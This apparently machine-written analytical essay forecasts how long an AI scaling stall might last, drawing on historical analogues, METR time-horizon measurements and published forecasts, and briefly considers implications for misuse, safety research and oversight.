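Assuming a constant rate is risky for the AI winters, because there were only two and they lasted nearly the same length of time. An analyst who expected a scaling stall to last about as long would predict recovery around the sixth year, and would stop using the winters as a guide if it hadn't come by the ninth.

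### How AI's features would move the weights

Three features best separated the earlier cases: a large next step, few or varied units, and no revenue from partial progress. Suppose an analyst judges that each feature doubles the odds of the slower class if AI has it, halves those odds if AI lacks it, and makes no difference if AI partly has it. In late 2026 AI partly has the first feature and lacks the other two, so even odds become 4 to 1 in favour of the winters, a weight of 80%. A few years into a stall, AI would fully have the first feature too, and the odds would fall to 2 to 1, a weight of 67%. The 67% weight is the better choice because the forecast assumes that a stall has happened.

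The factor of two is invented, and eight cases are far too few to measure it. With a factor of 1.5, the weight would be 60%. Two of the three features also overlap. Electric cars and orbital launch had none of the three but still stalled for decades, so the features may be of little use in predicting how soon a technology recovers.

The next table shows how much the weight matters. Its last two columns replace the two short winters with the single slump of about twenty years that the historian Thomas Haigh describes.

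| Starting weight on the winters | Ends within 10 years | Lasts 25 years or more | Ends within 10 years, Haigh's dates | Lasts 25 years or more, Haigh's dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 69% | 10% | 38% | 31% |
| 67% | 63% | 15% | 37% | 32% |
| 50% | 55% | 21% | 35% | 34% |
| 33% | 47% | 27% | 34% | 36% |

If Haigh is right, the two classes give nearly the same estimates, so the weights hardly matter. At a weight of 67%, an analyst who considers his account and the usual one equally likely gets a 50% chance of recovery within ten years and about a 24% chance of a lasting stall. Those are reasonable central estimates, but they are very uncertain because the plateau data omit both short pauses and abandoned technologies.

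Knowing why the stall began would help more than refining the scores. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, put the improvement in computing power per dollar at about 30% a year. If investors refused to pay for a training run that cost ten times too much, cheaper chips alone would bring it within reach after

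$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln 1.3} \approx 9 \text{ years}$$

AI companies pay for much of the progress in chips, so a bust would probably slow it. If progress slowed to 15% a year, the wait would be 16 or 17 years. Cheaper chips would help much less if the stall began because larger models had stopped getting better.

### Aircraft speed as a guide to AI

In May 2024 Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, compared AI scaling to aircraft speed and thought it more likely than not that scaling had run out. OpenAI released GPT-4o that month. According to figures that Hobbs and colleagues cite, it could, with 80% reliability, complete software tasks that take a person about two minutes. GPT-5, released fifteen months later, could do the same with tasks that take a person 26 minutes.

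Much of that gain came from training models to reason. If scaling includes that kind of training, Narayanan's guess was wrong within months. If it means only larger pretraining runs, his guess looked fairly good until early 2026, when OpenAI's pretraining losses began to fall much faster.

He soon became more cautious. Around the end of 2024, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor called it premature to declare model scaling dead in *Is AI progress slowing down?* They argued that developers had used most of the readily available data, but that nobody outside the companies knew how many new ideas developers had tried without success. They also predicted that letting models compute for longer before answering would bring quick gains in areas where a computer can check the answer, such as code and mathematics, but little gain in writing or translation.

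That prediction has done better than the comparison with aircraft. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes tests in which METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, none of which its staff found useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, while their performance on checkable tasks kept rising exponentially. Kapoor said he was not surprised that models struggled with open-ended work. The later forecast was more useful because it was based on how developers train models and was specific about where gains should appear.

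The aircraft comparison appeared again in February 2026, when Hobbs and colleagues described four ways AI might develop by 2030 and gave each a historical analogue. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adopted the scenarios.

| Scenario | Analogue | Software tasks AI could complete half the time in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Speed of passenger aircraft, level at about 500 knots since 1960 | 4 hours |
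| Progress slows | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1940s–60s | 2 days |
| Progress continues | Moore's law | 24 days |
| Progress accelerates | Falling cost of DNA sequencing, 2000–2020 | More than a month |

The last column uses METR's time horizon, which measures tasks by how long they take a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR runs a model on more than a hundred tasks and fits a curve for its chance of success. In simplified form,

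$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h_{50})^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task, $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and $h_{50}$ is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. A four-hour horizon therefore means failing half of all four-hour tasks.

For the stall scenario, Hobbs and colleagues doubled the horizon of GPT-5, the best model they had, to get a little over four and a half hours. Models had already passed that level before the paper came out.

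| Model | Time horizon at 50% success | Measurement published |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | December 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | February 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | About a work week | November 2026 |

The figure for Opus 4.5 comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, and the last figure comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* by Faisal (2026). Faisal also says that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. A 40-hour work week is roughly ten times the stall figure. It is also close to the level for slower progress in 2030, because the paper's arithmetic implies that its "days" have 24 hours.

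Even allowing for measurement error, the four-hour figure is too low. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but 40 hours divided by 2.3 is still 17. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) showed that some tenfold increases are much easier for AI than others, with 3 minutes to 30 much easier than 30 minutes to 5 hours. But the easy stretch lies between 2 and 30 minutes, well below the level in dispute.

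Only the number has proved wrong, though. Hobbs and colleagues gave the scenarios no probabilities, and they noted that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then reach a plateau. A stall that began now would leave AI at a much higher level than they described. The analogue contributed little to the forecast. Aircraft speed illustrates a plateau, as Moore's law illustrates steady growth, but neither shows which pattern AI will follow. Airliners have also gone more than sixty years without getting faster, whereas the scenario covers about five years.

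Forecasters who extended the trend did better but were still too cautious. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the best model's time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than 40 hours. By early March she thought this forecast was much too conservative, and by November the best model's horizon was about 40 hours.

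### Brooks's argument from steam

In *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does*, Rodney Brooks (2026) argues that AI's present methods, neural networks and reinforcement learning, may stop solving new problems, as steam engines eventually did, though he says nobody knows when. He recounts how steam engines pumped water out of coal mines from 1712, drove factories after an improvement more than fifty years later, powered ocean crossings from about 1838 and generated electricity after the turbine was invented in 1884. Around 1900 they stopped being the best answer to new problems. Petrol engines won the market for cars, and steam was no use for aircraft or rockets.

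He also argues that researchers should be developing alternatives to today's methods while those methods still succeed, because new technologies take decades of sustained work to become practical.

One reply is that people who needed mechanical power saw no stall around 1900, because petrol engines and electric motors took over where steam fell short. Steam also kept improving by other measures, such as the efficiency of steam power plants, which rose, with pauses, until about 1960. If AI followed this pattern, one method would give way to another while the field as a whole kept advancing, as happened when reasoning training took over from pretraining in 2024. Steam's timetable also gives little reason to expect a stall soon, since steam was dominant for almost two centuries and Brooks himself puts the history of machine learning at only 80 years.

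This reply works only if a successor technology is ready. Cars could switch to petrol because engineers had been developing petrol engines alongside steam ones. If almost everyone in AI is working on the same family of models when those models stop getting better, the decades that Brooks describes could begin then. His case for funding alternatives is therefore much stronger than his case for expecting a stall.

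### Common errors and which way they push

| Error | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|
| Choosing the class to fit a conclusion | Too long or too short, as the forecaster prefers |
| Treating one blocked input as a blocked technology | Stalls look likelier and longer than they are |
| Switching to a measure that is still rising | Hides a real stall |
| Switching to a stricter measure | Creates a false stall |
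| Trusting a test that models have nearly mastered | Creates a false stall |

Forecasters can choose the comparison that gives the answer they want, citing the AI winters for a short stall or Concorde for a long one. Reporting the results from both classes, 79% and 31% in the example above, lets readers see how this choice affects the forecast. Interests can shape forecasts even without a historical comparison. Narayanan and colleagues observe that Ilya Sutskever had reason to praise scaling while OpenAI was raising money, and reason to play it down once he ran a start-up with much less money.

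The clearest example of mistaking one input for the whole technology is the alarm of late 2024, when three news reports described trouble with the next models at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Narayanan and colleagues pointed out that failed training runs or slow fine-tuning could explain the delays just as well as a limit to scaling. Money is the one input whose shortage would affect the whole technology, because every other input depends on it.

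An honest analyst could report rapid progress or almost none, depending on the success rate used. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, the time horizon at 50% success doubled, while the horizon at 80% success went from 26 minutes to 27.

Moving from tests to real work makes a far bigger difference. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that extending METR's chart would give the best models of early September a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. That is 133 times the figure of about 12 minutes implied by OpenAI's reports of work inside the company. Naam concludes that AI is much weaker at real work than the charts suggest, and improving more slowly. Critics told him that the index behind his estimate may be unsuitable and that Anthropic may be well ahead of the other two companies. Even if he is right about the level, an analyst who followed METR's chart until September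 and then switched to OpenAI's data would wrongly record a collapse.

Tests can also become too easy. In May 2026 METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with the tasks it had. Its 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added longer tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes the abilities that matter for AI research as increasingly hard to measure.

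### What each outcome would mean for AI risk

Existing models would keep spreading during a stall of any length. Hobbs and colleagues assume this in their stall scenario. In the plateau scenario of the appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI*, large companies adopt AI first and small ones struggle to follow. Narayanan and colleagues note that the technology behind the web was mostly settled by the mid-1990s, but developers needed another one or two decades to realise its potential. On that timetable, if a stall began in 2028, AI's effects on work, fraud and politics would still be growing around 2040.

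Misuse could get worse even if the best models stopped improving, because open-weight models would catch up and users can strip the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. Defenders would also benefit, because they could prepare for abilities that had stopped changing. The arguments about losing control of AI would be put on hold during a stall but would remain unresolved.

A temporary stall would give safety researchers several years to work with models that weren't improving, which they have never had, but their funding might shrink along with the industry. Hardware would accumulate or get cheaper. If computing power per dollar grew 30% a year, the same money would buy 5.5 times as much after 6.5 years and about 700 times as much after 25.

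Under the 2020 scaling law, 5.5 times the compute lowers a model's loss by only 8%, and 700 times lowers it by 28%. If developers went back to the old method after a stall, hardware alone would therefore not make the restart explosive. A new method that used computing power better would be more worrying. Its inventors could run it at once in existing data centres, without the years of construction that each increase in scale now requires. Society would get less warning than it does from steady progress. This danger is greatest when a stall comes from a lack of ideas. If money was the obstacle, developers would probably return step by step as costs fell.

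After a lasting stall, governments would have had decades to adapt to the models they had, but also to close their testing institutes. Most of the people who remembered the last period of rapid progress would have retired. A restart would be less likely in any given year than during a short stall, but fewer people would be watching for it.

Early in a stall, nobody could tell which kind it was. After ten years without progress, the model above, with equal starting weights, still gives a 42% chance of recovery in the next decade. After twenty years, the chance of a restart in the next year is about 5%. That is high enough to justify keeping a small group of specialists to test new models and track large training runs.
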